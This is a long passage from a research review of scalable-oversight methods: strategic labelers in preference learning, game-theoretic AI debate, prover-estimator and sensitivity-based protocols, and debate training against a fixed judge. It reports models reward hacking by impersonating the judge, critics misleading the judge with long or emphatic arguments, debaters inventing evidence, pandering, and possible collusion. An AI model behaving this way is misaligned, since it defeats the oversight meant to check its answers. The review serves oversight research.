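1. For each labeler separately, find the best-fitting weights and draw a set of plausible weights around them, as Zhu and colleagues did for all the data together.
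2. Pick one set of weights per labeler from these sets and take the median weight for each feature separately. Doing this in every possible way gives a range of medians.
3. Choose the policy with the highest average reward under whichever of these medians makes that reward lowest.

They assume that the language model can raise or lower each feature without affecting how far it can move the others. If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, only the sign of the median weight on each feature would matter. Suppose three labelers put weights of −0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 on humour. The median is 0.2, so the model is as funny as it can be. The labeler who dislikes humour could report −5 and the median would still be 0.2. Honesty is then a dominant strategy. The assumption that features can be moved independently is strong, because features of real answers, such as detail and brevity, often conflict.

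Labelers again have a reason to exaggerate when the developer has to estimate their weights from noisy choices. Suppose the middle labeler's weight is now 0.1, and the developer knows it only to within 0.3 but knows the other two exactly. The median could then be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.4. If the model can set humour anywhere from −1 to 1, the cautious choice is 0, because moving either way might do harm. If the labeler instead acts as though the weight were 0.9, the developer infers that the median is at least 0.6, and the model sets humour to 1. This raises the labeler's true reward from 0 to 0.1. The labeler only has to choose the funnier of two answers one unit apart 71% of the time instead of 52%.

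Kleine Buening and colleagues bound what a labeler can gain in this way. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is no more than

constant × κ√((d + log(k/δ))/n)

where κ is small if the labeler's comparisons cover the features of every policy that training might produce. Halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons from each labeler. Coverage of the best policy alone isn't enough, because a lie could lead the developer to almost any policy.

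They also bound how far the average reward falls short of the best possible. Leaving out constants and a similar factor for coverage, the shortfall is at most

√(d log(k/δ)/k) + k√((d + log(k/δ))/n)

The first term is the loss from using the median instead of the mean, and the second is the loss from estimating the weights. Adding labelers reduces the first but increases the second, so if the number of labelers doubles, each must provide about four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant. The same bound holds if labelers follow any dominant strategy instead of being honest, because such a strategy may exaggerate a weight but never reverses its sign.

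The first term shrinks only if the median weights approach the mean weights as more labelers join, which happens when opinions are spread symmetrically but not when a minority feels strongly. If 70% of labelers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 30% give it 1, the mean is 0.23 but the median is −0.1, however many labelers there are. The language model would then avoid the feature even though it would raise the average reward, and the minority that max-min training was designed to protect would lose most.

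### Counting votes instead of strengths

All the lies in these examples change how strongly a labeler seems to feel. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues prove that rules which use only the direction of each preference can be exactly strategyproof. Under one such rule, every labeler votes for one of two answers, and more votes for an answer never make the language model less likely to give it, so a labeler can do no better than to vote for the answer they prefer. Another rule picks a labeler at random for each prompt and gives the answer that person would choose.

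Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback approaches a rule of this kind if labelers always choose the answer they prefer. The proof again relies on weighted-sum rewards, and also assumes that training prompts resemble those in use. If labelers sometimes choose the answer they like less, the strength of their preferences matters again. Someone who would honestly choose an answer 60% of the time can make the model give it more often by choosing it every time. The result is therefore compatible with the finding by Kleine Buening and colleagues that existing methods aren't strategyproof, since the labelers they study make noisy choices that reveal how strongly they feel.

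Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much welfare the random-labeler rule can lose by ignoring the strength of people's preferences. The worst cases arise when most people slightly prefer one answer and a few people strongly prefer the other. In four real datasets, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, they found no such extreme pattern, and the rule lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare.

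Still, some of the 2,387 people in the data on chatbot answers would have been better off with a model that chose at random, both under the random-labeler rule and when maximizing total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues could prevent this by setting a minimum welfare for everyone, but average welfare fell. The highest minimum that everyone can have at once is the max-min value. But to calculate it, a developer needs to know how strongly people feel, and if the developer asks them, Ana again has a reason to exaggerate.

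Developers could also pay labelers to answer honestly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes for combining several reward models, and others that reward honest opinions when nobody can check the answer. For a labeler like Ana to answer honestly, the payment would have to be worth more to her than shifting the model's behavior.

How much of this happens in practice probably depends on what labelers know and want. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats them as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their answers. Someone paid per comparison may not care about the result, but a user or campaign group invited to give feedback may care a lot. According to *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), existing methods that adjust each worker's influence over time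 still largely assume workers are honest.

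## Debate before a judge with aims of their own

Labelers may misreport their preferences to change how a language model behaves. Debaters also have something to gain, and they adapt their arguments to whoever decides the winner. The judge may have aims too, such as finding out which debater knows more, and may change her verdicts according to how she expects the debaters to behave. Most analyses instead treat the judge as a fixed rule that turns arguments into a verdict. When the judge has her own aims, whether debaters benefit from honesty depends on what she can check for herself, and sometimes on what she does when two answers look equally good.

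### The hope that lies are hard to defend

In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the two systems state their answers and then take turns making short statements to the judge. In one example, a system recommends a holiday in Bali, its opponent objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the first replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until the judge can settle the remaining point.

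Irving and colleagues hoped that if lies are harder to defend than to expose, both systems would tell the truth in every equilibrium, meaning every set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Both systems may give the same answer, so neither has to lie.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. When the pixels were random, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake one. They stress that debate needs a constraint like this, since nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. They also worry that human judges may believe whatever they want to hear.

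Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, worked out when the truth wins in a simple model. Both debaters know all the facts, and each can reveal N of them. They never lie about a fact, because the judge could check it. Each debater starts by stating an answer between 0 and 1, and the one whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins. Debaters therefore do best by predicting what the judge will believe. If the question depends on at most N facts, either debater can reveal them all, so the best answer is the true one.

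With more facts, honesty can lose badly. Suppose a claim is true only if ten conditions all hold, each has a 50% chance of holding, and each debater can reveal two facts. If all ten hold, a debater who defends the claim can confirm only two, while the opponent talks about something irrelevant. The judge then gives the claim a probability of 1 in 256. Both debaters therefore do best to answer 1 in 256, although both know that the claim is true.

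This judge updates correctly on each fact but ignores the debaters' reasons for revealing it. A more strategic judge would conclude that all ten conditions hold, because the opponent would have revealed any that failed. Kovařík and Carey deliberately treat the judge as part of the rules instead of as a player, so their model doesn't include this reasoning.

### An expert, a quack and a judge who must choose

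In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) model the judge as a player in the game. Their main application is a person comparing two chatbots, where only one has access to the information needed to answer a question and the other can only produce a plausible answer.

In the model, the truth is a number that is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. One speaker, the expert, knows it, and the other, the quack, knows nothing about it. The judge can't tell who is who, but she has a private signal:

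signal = truth + noise

The noise is equally likely to be anything between −e and e, where e is at most 1. The two speakers each name a number at the same time, and the judge then picks one of the speakers. She wants to pick the expert. Each speaker wants only to be picked.

Suppose the expert tells the truth and the quack names a number at random from the whole range. Let e be 0.5, so that a number is plausible to the judge if it is within 0.5 of her signal. The expert's number is always plausible. If the quack's is not, the judge knows which speaker is the expert. If both are plausible, her evidence favours neither speaker, so she will be right half the time whichever she picks.

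### Two optimal ways to break a tie

If the judge breaks such a tie by tossing a coin, the quack does better by saying 0 than by naming a random number. The judge's signal is more often near the middle of the range than near its ends, so a quack who says 0 is plausible 50% of the time, while one who says 1 is plausible only 25% of the time. Hörner and Onuchic call this strategy pandering, because the quack says what the judge is most likely to find believable.

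Once the quack panders, the expert may have a reason to lie too. Suppose the judge learns that the quack always names a number between −0.1 and 0.1. If both speakers name plausible numbers and only one number is outside that range, she will pick the speaker who named it. An expert who knows the truth is 0.05 then wins about 53% of the time by saying so, but 94% of the time by saying 0.11.

In Hörner and Onuchic's solution, the judge favours whichever of two plausible numbers is further from 0. In one version of their rule, she picks that number with a probability that depends on its distance from 0. When e is 0.5, the probability rises from 50% for numbers near 0 to 63% at 0.5 and 83% at 1. The table shows how this affects the quack when the expert is honest.

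| Quack's number | Chance that it is plausible | Chance that he wins if she tosses a coin | Chance that he wins if she favours extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 22% | 21% |
| 1 | 25% | 12.5% | 21% |

The judge favours extreme numbers just enough to offset their lower plausibility, so the quack has no reason to prefer one number to another and may as well choose at random. But if she always picked the more extreme number, a quack who said 1 would win 25% of the time and one who said 0 would never win, so he would exaggerate instead of pandering.

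Hörner and Onuchic prove that honesty is the expert's only best strategy under this rule, whatever the truth is. For example, an expert who knows that the truth is 0 wins 71% of the time by saying so. If he exaggerates and says 0.5, he wins more of the ties, but his number is implausible half the time, and he wins at most 64% overall.

The judge picks the expert with probability

1 − e/2 + e²/6

which is 79% when e is 0.5. No other equilibrium gives her a better chance, and neither does any other debate format or any rule that she could commit to in advance.

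As long as the expert is honest and the quack names numbers at random, breaking ties by tossing a coin also gives the evaluator a 79% chance of picking the expert. Both ways of breaking ties are therefore optimal for her, but only favouring extremes gives the speakers a reason to keep behaving this way. If she tosses a coin and the quack switches to 0, her chance of picking the expert falls to 75%. Ties let the forecaster shade her report in the earlier example with the zero-one score, whereas here they leave the evaluator a choice of rule, and that choice determines whether honesty is rewarded.

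### How much depends on the judge's habits

The judge is indifferent when ties arise, so her payoff gives her no reason to break them in the helpful way. There is also an equilibrium in which both speakers ignore the truth and she picks one at random. The theorem shows that a judge can support honesty without ever rewarding an answer she finds less credible, but not that ordinary judges will do so.

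The result also holds under some other assumptions, though. If the noise in the judge's signal follows a smooth curve instead of being uniform, the quack uses moderate numbers somewhat more often than an honest expert would. This gives the judge a reason of her own to favor the more extreme number, and the expert still tells the truth. The expert also stays honest if the speakers have unequal reputations. For example, when e is 0.5 and the judge is initially two-thirds sure that one speaker is the expert, that speaker names only numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 if he is the quack.

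The expert doesn't have to know the exact truth either, as long as the quack's information is a degraded copy of the expert's. If each has an independent clue, the proof no longer applies. Real debaters may often be in this position, because two language models can each know things the other doesn't.

For chatbots, the model suggests that it matters how developers turn a person's judgment into a reward. If they reward each answer according to how likely the evaluator thinks it is that the chatbot was informed, two equally plausible answers get the same reward. This has the same effect as choosing between them by coin toss, and an uninformed chatbot learns to say what the evaluator expects. Hörner and Onuchic connect this to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they already believe. An evaluator who instead chooses between the answers can favour the less expected one when both seem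 equally plausible. Hörner and Onuchic also predict that an uninformed chatbot's false answers will be more cautious when it already has a good reputation. Researchers could test this by changing the chatbot's name shown to evaluators.

### When competition guarantees nothing

Hörner and Onuchic's judge can catch some lies because she has information that the speakers can't see. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, analyse a judge without that advantage. One debater argues that the answer to a question is yes, the other argues that it is no, and each cares only about the verdict. The judge starts with X₀, the answers and reasons that the two models gave before the debate, and then reads their messages, M. The paper measures the risk of competitive debate as

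min over J of max over equilibria of P(J(X₀, M) ≠ Y)

where Y is the right answer and J is the judge's way of reaching a verdict. The judge chooses the best J she can, but then faces the equilibrium between the debaters that is worst for her. Chen and colleagues prove that this risk equals the error rate she could achieve from X₀ alone:

1. The risk can't be higher, because she can ignore the debate.
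2. It can't be lower, because for every J there is an equilibrium in which the messages reveal nothing new about the answer. The debaters' payoffs depend only on the verdict, so arguments that are best replies to each other when the answer is yes are also best replies when it is no. The debaters can therefore argue in the same way in both cases.

Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. If a judge would be wrong 30% of the time without a debate, competition alone doesn't guarantee that a debate will make her wrong less often.

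Chen and colleagues call their result a worst case and acknowledge that other researchers have observed informative debates. But in their model, a better equilibrium wouldn't help if both debaters know the answer. For any given J and X₀, the debate is a zero-sum game, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Kovařík and Carey note that each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of such a game. The debaters play the same game whether the right answer is yes or no, so the side arguing for yes wins equally often in both cases. She therefore learns nothing about the answer from the verdict that she couldn't get from X₀.

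Informative debates must therefore depend on something outside this model. The most important candidate is evidence that limits what a liar can say. In *AI safety via debate*, the liar couldn't invent pixels. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) studies rivals who choose which experiments to run instead of just talking, and finds that competition between them always benefits a single listener. Some debate protocols also come with proofs. For example, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proves that honesty is a dominant strategy in its protocol, which lets a debater point the human judge to a flawed sub-claim.

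A judge's own knowledge can also make debate informative if the debaters can't predict it. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) explains that speakers who don't care about the truth never strictly prefer an informative strategy when the listener responds only to their messages, because they can do just as well by sending the same mix of messages whatever the truth is. Hörner and Onuchic's expert strictly prefers honesty because the judge's signal depends on the truth, so a false number is more likely to conflict with it. The 2024 paper adds that even a slight concern for the truth can give speakers a strict preference for informative messages.

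### What experiments with judges have found

Experimental results broadly fit this explanation. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier studies, which found that debate helped when the debaters had read a text that the judge couldn't see. When judges had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat having the judges answer directly.

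Their own experiment gave the debaters no hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, before judges who weren't experts in the field. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. With a single AI consultant arguing for one assigned answer, accuracy didn't really change (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The judges' general knowledge may have served the same role as Hörner and Onuchic's private signal, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

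Results with AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be due to chance.

Comparing debate with a single consultant can make debate look better than it is. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), several studies found judges more accurate with a debate than with a consultant that had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that this requirement can make the consultant look artificially bad, since it has to argue for answers it wouldn't endorse. The judges' own accuracy before the debate is a better baseline, and Carro and colleagues report it.

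Their debaters followed prompts and had no training against these judges. The gain therefore shows that current models can inform people by arguing, but not that they would still do so after extensive training to win, which is the situation the equilibrium analysis describes.

### Competitive debate about errors

Chen and colleagues tested competitive debate on a task where it did much worse than the theory's worst case. Language models had to decide whether an answer written by GPT-4 contained a mistake. The answers came from three kinds of task: writing maths problems to a specification, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question was answerable. The score was F2, which combines the share of real mistakes that a model catches (recall) with the share of its alarms that are correct (precision):

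F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

F2 gives more weight to recall than to precision, so missing a mistake lowers the score more than raising a false alarm does. The table gives the average F2, out of 100, for six pairings of models. The model named first also served as the judge, and the first two rows show the same pair with the judging role swapped.

| Judge and first debater | Second debater | Stronger model alone | Competitive debate | Collaborative debate |
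|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini | 82.2 | 80.2 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | Mistral Small | 82.2 | 34.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral Small | 81.7 | 63.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 84.7 |

Competitive debate scored between 2 and 57 points below the stronger model working alone. Recall fell sharply because debaters persuaded the judge that faulty answers were fine. Chen and colleagues found that competing debaters often invented evidence and made overconfident claims.

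A babbling equilibrium would not produce these losses, because a rational judge who learns nothing from a debate does as well as she would have without it. GPT-4o mini scored 82.2 alone but 24.9 when it judged a debate with DeepSeek-R1. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that these judges were gullible than that competition makes arguments uninformative. The first two rows support this reading, since changing the judge changed the competitive score by 24 points even though the debaters were the same two models.

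The format also put competitive debate at a disadvantage. It required a debate even when both models already agreed on an answer, so one of them had to argue against its own judgment. When Chen and colleagues skipped those debates, competitive debate improved, but it still scored below the collaborative version for every pair.

### Asking the debaters to cooperate

In the collaborative version, each debater is prompted to supply evidence that the other has missed and to concede the other's correct points. Each must also identify possible weaknesses in its own arguments, state how confident it is, and support its claims with quotations, which the system checks word for word against the source. This version beat the stronger single model in four of the six pairings. In repeated runs with the two closely matched models, GPT-4o mini and Llama, the advantage was 2.6 points with one as judge and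 2.1 with the other.

Chen and colleagues also compared it with a version in which debaters try to reach agreement. That version scored closer, 85.0 against 86.3 in the first pairing, but strong models sometimes gave up correct answers to agree with weaker ones.

They also offer a proof that collaboration does at least as well as competition, but the result is weaker than it seems because it compares the competitive equilibrium that is worst for the judge with the collaborative equilibrium that is best for her. The proof also assumes that each collaborating debater's payoff is the amount of information its message adds about the right answer. In effect, this rewards the debater for improving the judge's log score, so a developer would need to know the right answer to give the reward. The debaters in the experiments received no such reward and cooperated because they were prompted to.

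*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on expert-level questions. Two models that disagree look for the specific point that causes their disagreement, and after each exchange, each model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model then judges the result. The judge's accuracy averaged 62.1%, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate in which neither side could concede. Jiang and colleagues also prove that this method has an advantage when the judge is weak enough and both models have reasonably calibrated confidence.

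The method works by moving much of the decision from the judge to the debaters. Once the debaters agree, the judge nearly always accepts their answer, which helps if the answer is right and does harm if it is wrong. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions, and say that standard debate and their own method are similarly vulnerable to a fundamentally dishonest model.

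Cooperation also weakens the main safeguard Irving and colleagues had in mind, an opponent who is rewarded for exposing lies. Kovařík and Carey warn that without zero-sum rewards, debaters may collude by keeping quiet about each other's errors. If training rewards both models whenever the judge accepts a shared answer, neither has a reason to point out that the answer is wrong.

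## Debate training with an adversarial critic and a fixed judge

A critic rewarded only when the judge rejects an answer has a reason to point out the answer's errors. Suppose an answer rests on several claims. The critic picks one, the judge checks it, and the answer wins only if that claim holds up. If the critic always picks the weakest claim, the answer effectively gets the lowest score among its claims. It then wins exactly when all its claims are true, so a reporter who knows the truth does best to tell it. Optimizing against the worst case still rewards honesty here, as it did with reward models that all rank the honest answer first.

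Debate training can stop rewarding honesty if the critic can't find the flaw in a false answer, or if it can persuade the judge that a true answer has one. Theorists have concentrated on flaws that critics can't find, and they assume a fixed judge who answers small questions correctly. In experiments with trained models, the bigger problem has been critics that win by misleading the judge.

### Flaws that neither side can find

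*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. A quick test shows that the product of two large primes isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. One debater, Alice, claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, knows that one of these claims is false, but not which one, so he challenges one at random. Alice divides that interval into ten more, and so on. After six rounds, there is only a one-in-a-million chance that Bob has picked the interval containing the factor every time. Alice therefore almost always wins, even though both debaters know that she is wrong.

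Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020 after it came up in experiments. The original theory of debate avoided it only by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, which dates from 2025, doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true. Alice picks one where she thinks his probability is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. In the last round, a human judge settles the remaining subclaim, and Alice receives

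a × (y − q)

where q is Bob's probability and y is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. The factor a is 1 if Alice called his probability too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she accepted it. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Payments in earlier rounds compare Bob's probability for a claim with what his probabilities for its subclaims imply, so contradicting himself costs him money.

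In the prime-number example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice can't find the factor either, she can't tell which of his probabilities is too high, so she expects to gain nothing by challenging any of them.

Bob has an incentive to be honest because Alice can call his number, q, either too high or too low. If she always called it too low, he would do best to say 100%, and if she always called it too high, 0%. When she knows no more than he does and his belief is p, the most he can expect to lose in the last round is |p − q|, which is zero only if he is honest. The improper scoring rules U and D together gave the pessimistic forecaster the same incentive. But if Alice knows the truth, y, she can always pick the right direction, and Bob loses |y − q|. That penalty encourages him to exaggerate, as it did the forecaster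 who believed 70%. The protocol therefore needs Bob to know about as much as Alice.

It also needs arguments that don't depend too delicately on any one subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if giving each subclaim a chance of at most ε of being wrong gives the conclusion a chance of at most ρε of being wrong. (They corrected an error in this definition in July 2026.) Payments grow by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest Alice eventually recovers whatever Bob's early lies cost her. If she has a stable argument and can answer all its subclaims, she expects to earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the depth of the debate. Whatever strategy she uses, some Bob can hold her average earnings to

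P(Alice is right)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is an error that shrinks as Bob gets more computing power. An Alice who is wrong on a tenth of the questions therefore gives up about a tenth of her earnings.

This leads to a guarantee about Stackelberg equilibria, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then plays his best response. If Alice nearly always has a stable argument she can defend, she answers all but a small fraction of the questions correctly in every such equilibrium. The guarantee is an average over questions, so she may still lie successfully on a particular one.

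Bob's reply also depends on Alice's strategy, and the proof doesn't provide a practical way to find that reply. It shows that a suitable Bob exists by constructing him with a procedure that needs the right answers at every step, so in practice he has to be found through training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. The number of subclaims per step also has to stay small, because going from three to six raises the bound on Bob's computation about a thousandfold.

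The one attempt at such training has had little success. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions. They updated the estimator after every batch of debates, using the Brier score, and the prover after every fifth batch. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy hovered around 60% and the prover barely changed its behaviour. The larger models' scores didn't settle either, and the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can learn, but say the results don't refute the theory. The results fit a simpler explanation equally well, which is that models this small couldn't produce coherent arguments, so the experiment didn't really test the incentives.

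### Checking one piece of evidence at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol with a stronger guarantee. Under this protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters on each individual question, and Bob's strategy no longer depends on Alice's.

Their example is a claim that is true if most of the relevant published papers are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. Even with no idea which papers she has lied about, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, just over a quarter, of exposing a lie.

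Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A single lie could change the result, and a random check would find it only 2% of the time. Under the protocol, Bob can show that her argument is too sensitive to individual errors, and she loses immediately.

To decide what is too sensitive, Bob gives every subclaim a weight. Any set of errors that would overturn Alice's conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1, and he makes the sum of all the weights as small as he can. That sum, ρ, is called the fractional block sensitivity, and it turns out to be the same quantity as the stability limit in prover-estimator debate. The rest of the argument is short:

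1. If ρ is above a limit set in advance, Alice loses.
2. Otherwise, Bob picks each subclaim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ.
3. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false subclaims have a total weight of at least 1, so he picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ.

When Alice says that 66 papers support her, each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is about 3.9, but when she says that 50 do, each gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. Her argument about prime numbers has a sensitivity of 10 because one false interval out of ten overturns it, so it would fail under a limit of 4.

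If a subclaim is still too complicated for a human to judge, Alice breaks it down and Bob picks again. Over d levels, the chance of exposing a lie is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this bound is 1 in 64, and about 190 repetitions raise it to 95%. Checking everything would take 99³ human judgments, or nearly a million. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every repetition.

The guarantee requires both sides to agree in advance on how subclaims combine into a conclusion, such as by majority vote. It also requires Alice to be able to answer every subclaim in an argument that passes the sensitivity test. Finally, the guarantee treats a human's answer to the final question as correct by definition, so if people share a mistaken belief, the protocol rewards Alice for agreeing with it.

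An honest debater can still lose if the evidence for a true claim is fragile. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. If Alice says so, she loses at once. If she says 66, she is lying about 16 papers, but one random check catches her only 24% of the time. Exaggerating therefore works better for her in a single debate, though she would probably be caught over repeated debates. Long mathematical proofs are fragile in the same way, because one wrong step can ruin them. For such claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check, and keeping debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

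Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and reading the answers. They give the side checking Alice every advantage, including an honest Bob and a full view of her subclaims at every level. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the final questions are all different, reaching the right verdict with an error rate of at most e still takes at least

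(1 − 2e)ρᵈ

human answers. With a sensitivity of 4, three levels and an error rate of 10%, that means at least 52. If the checkers ask fewer questions, there is always some set of answers that would reverse the conclusion but that they are unlikely to ask about. A better protocol would have to exploit some knowledge of how people reach their judgments.

### Average and worst-case error

The difference between a guarantee that holds on average and one that holds for every question matters most when a dishonest system can choose where to cheat. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studies a weak but trusted verifier that questions a stronger, untrusted prover, for instance about whether a program meets its specification. If ℓ(x) is the chance that the verifier reaches the wrong verdict on program x, the average loss is the mean of ℓ(x) over all programs and the worst-case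 loss is its largest value.

A verifier that is always wrong about 1% of programs and right about the rest has an average loss of 1% and a worst-case loss of 100%. One that is wrong 5% of the time about every program has a loss of 5% by both measures. The second verifier has a higher average loss but is easier to fix. If its errors are independent, running the check three times and taking the majority verdict reduces them to 0.7% on every program. Repetition doesn't help the first verifier, which is wrong about the same programs every time. Repeating the debate about the 99 papers works because, as with the second verifier's errors, every false claim has some chance of being exposed.

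Hammond and Adam-Day prove that if training minimizes worst-case loss, the Stackelberg equilibria in which the verifier commits first correspond to valid proof systems. In a valid system, the verifier usually accepts correct programs with the prover's help and usually rejects incorrect ones no matter what the prover says. Developers normally minimize average loss instead. This is enough if the worst case in the training data resembles the worst case overall, and if the verifier with the lowest average loss on that data also has nearly the lowest possible worst-case loss on it. Otherwise, developers can add an adversary that searches for the programs on which the verifier does worst.

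The main experiment used GPT-4o as the prover and GPT-4o mini as the verifier, which had to spot programs with a subtle inserted bug. After training, the two best protocols raised the verifier's accuracy by about 11% compared with a verifier trained alone. Another measure was the number of programs that the verifier got wrong in all ten repeated checks. Most protocols reduced that number, and one in which the verifier could cross-examine two provers reduced it most. The training didn't target worst-case loss, so these results don't test the theorem directly.

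### Training against a frozen judge

The verifier in that experiment learned from labelled examples. When labels aren't available, developers may use a fixed language model as the judge and train another model using its judgments as the reward. This is one form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and it is vulnerable to reward hacking.

Early researchers on trained debaters tested whether they made the judge more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that they did on reading-comprehension questions, though their debaters had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (August 2026) instead tested whether debate training improves the answers themselves.

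The experiment trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on maths problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve 67% of the test problems. The model in training played both sides of the debate, writing solutions as the solver and arguing against them as the critic. The judge read both sides and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, because averaging several votes makes the reward less noisy. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest, so six votes out of eight gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

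For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained the model against the same judge without a critic, and also with rewards based on verified answers. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with verified answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training with the judge alone and training with verified answers.

The results after the peak are probably more important. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. By 30% through training, about 90% of the solver's answers contained commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before. This stability would be valuable in practice because a developer with no answer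 key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

The difference in peak accuracy is less certain because it comes from three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate training used a quarter of the learning rate used without a critic, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so some of the delay in reward hacking may reflect slower learning.

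Simpler ways of helping the judge didn't work. Asking it to choose between two solutions led to faster reward hacking, and making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered the solver's peak accuracy. Using a critic that didn't train alongside the solver gave results similar to or worse than using no critic.

### Critics that exploit the judge

In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments, the critic had no length limit. Its critiques became much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge tended to believe longer arguments. The critic's reward depends only on votes against the solution, so it earns as much reward for misleading the judge about a correct solution as for exposing an incorrect one. Once the critic wins almost every time, the solver's reward is close to zero whether its solution is right or wrong, so the solver can't learn from it.

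Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words on each critique, with a penalty for exceeding them, prevented this. But 100 words may be too few for a critic to explain a subtle error clearly to the judge. The limits also didn't make the critic honest. At 150 words, it used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, although the solver's accuracy held up. Kenton and colleagues believe that, with current models and protocols, debate training leads debaters to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

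Instructions did not work as a substitute for a restraint on the critic. One prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a critic told to attack. The same pressure could also favour accuracy, because when a prompt told the solver to give wrong answers, training overrode that instruction too, and the solver's accuracy recovered to about the usual peak.

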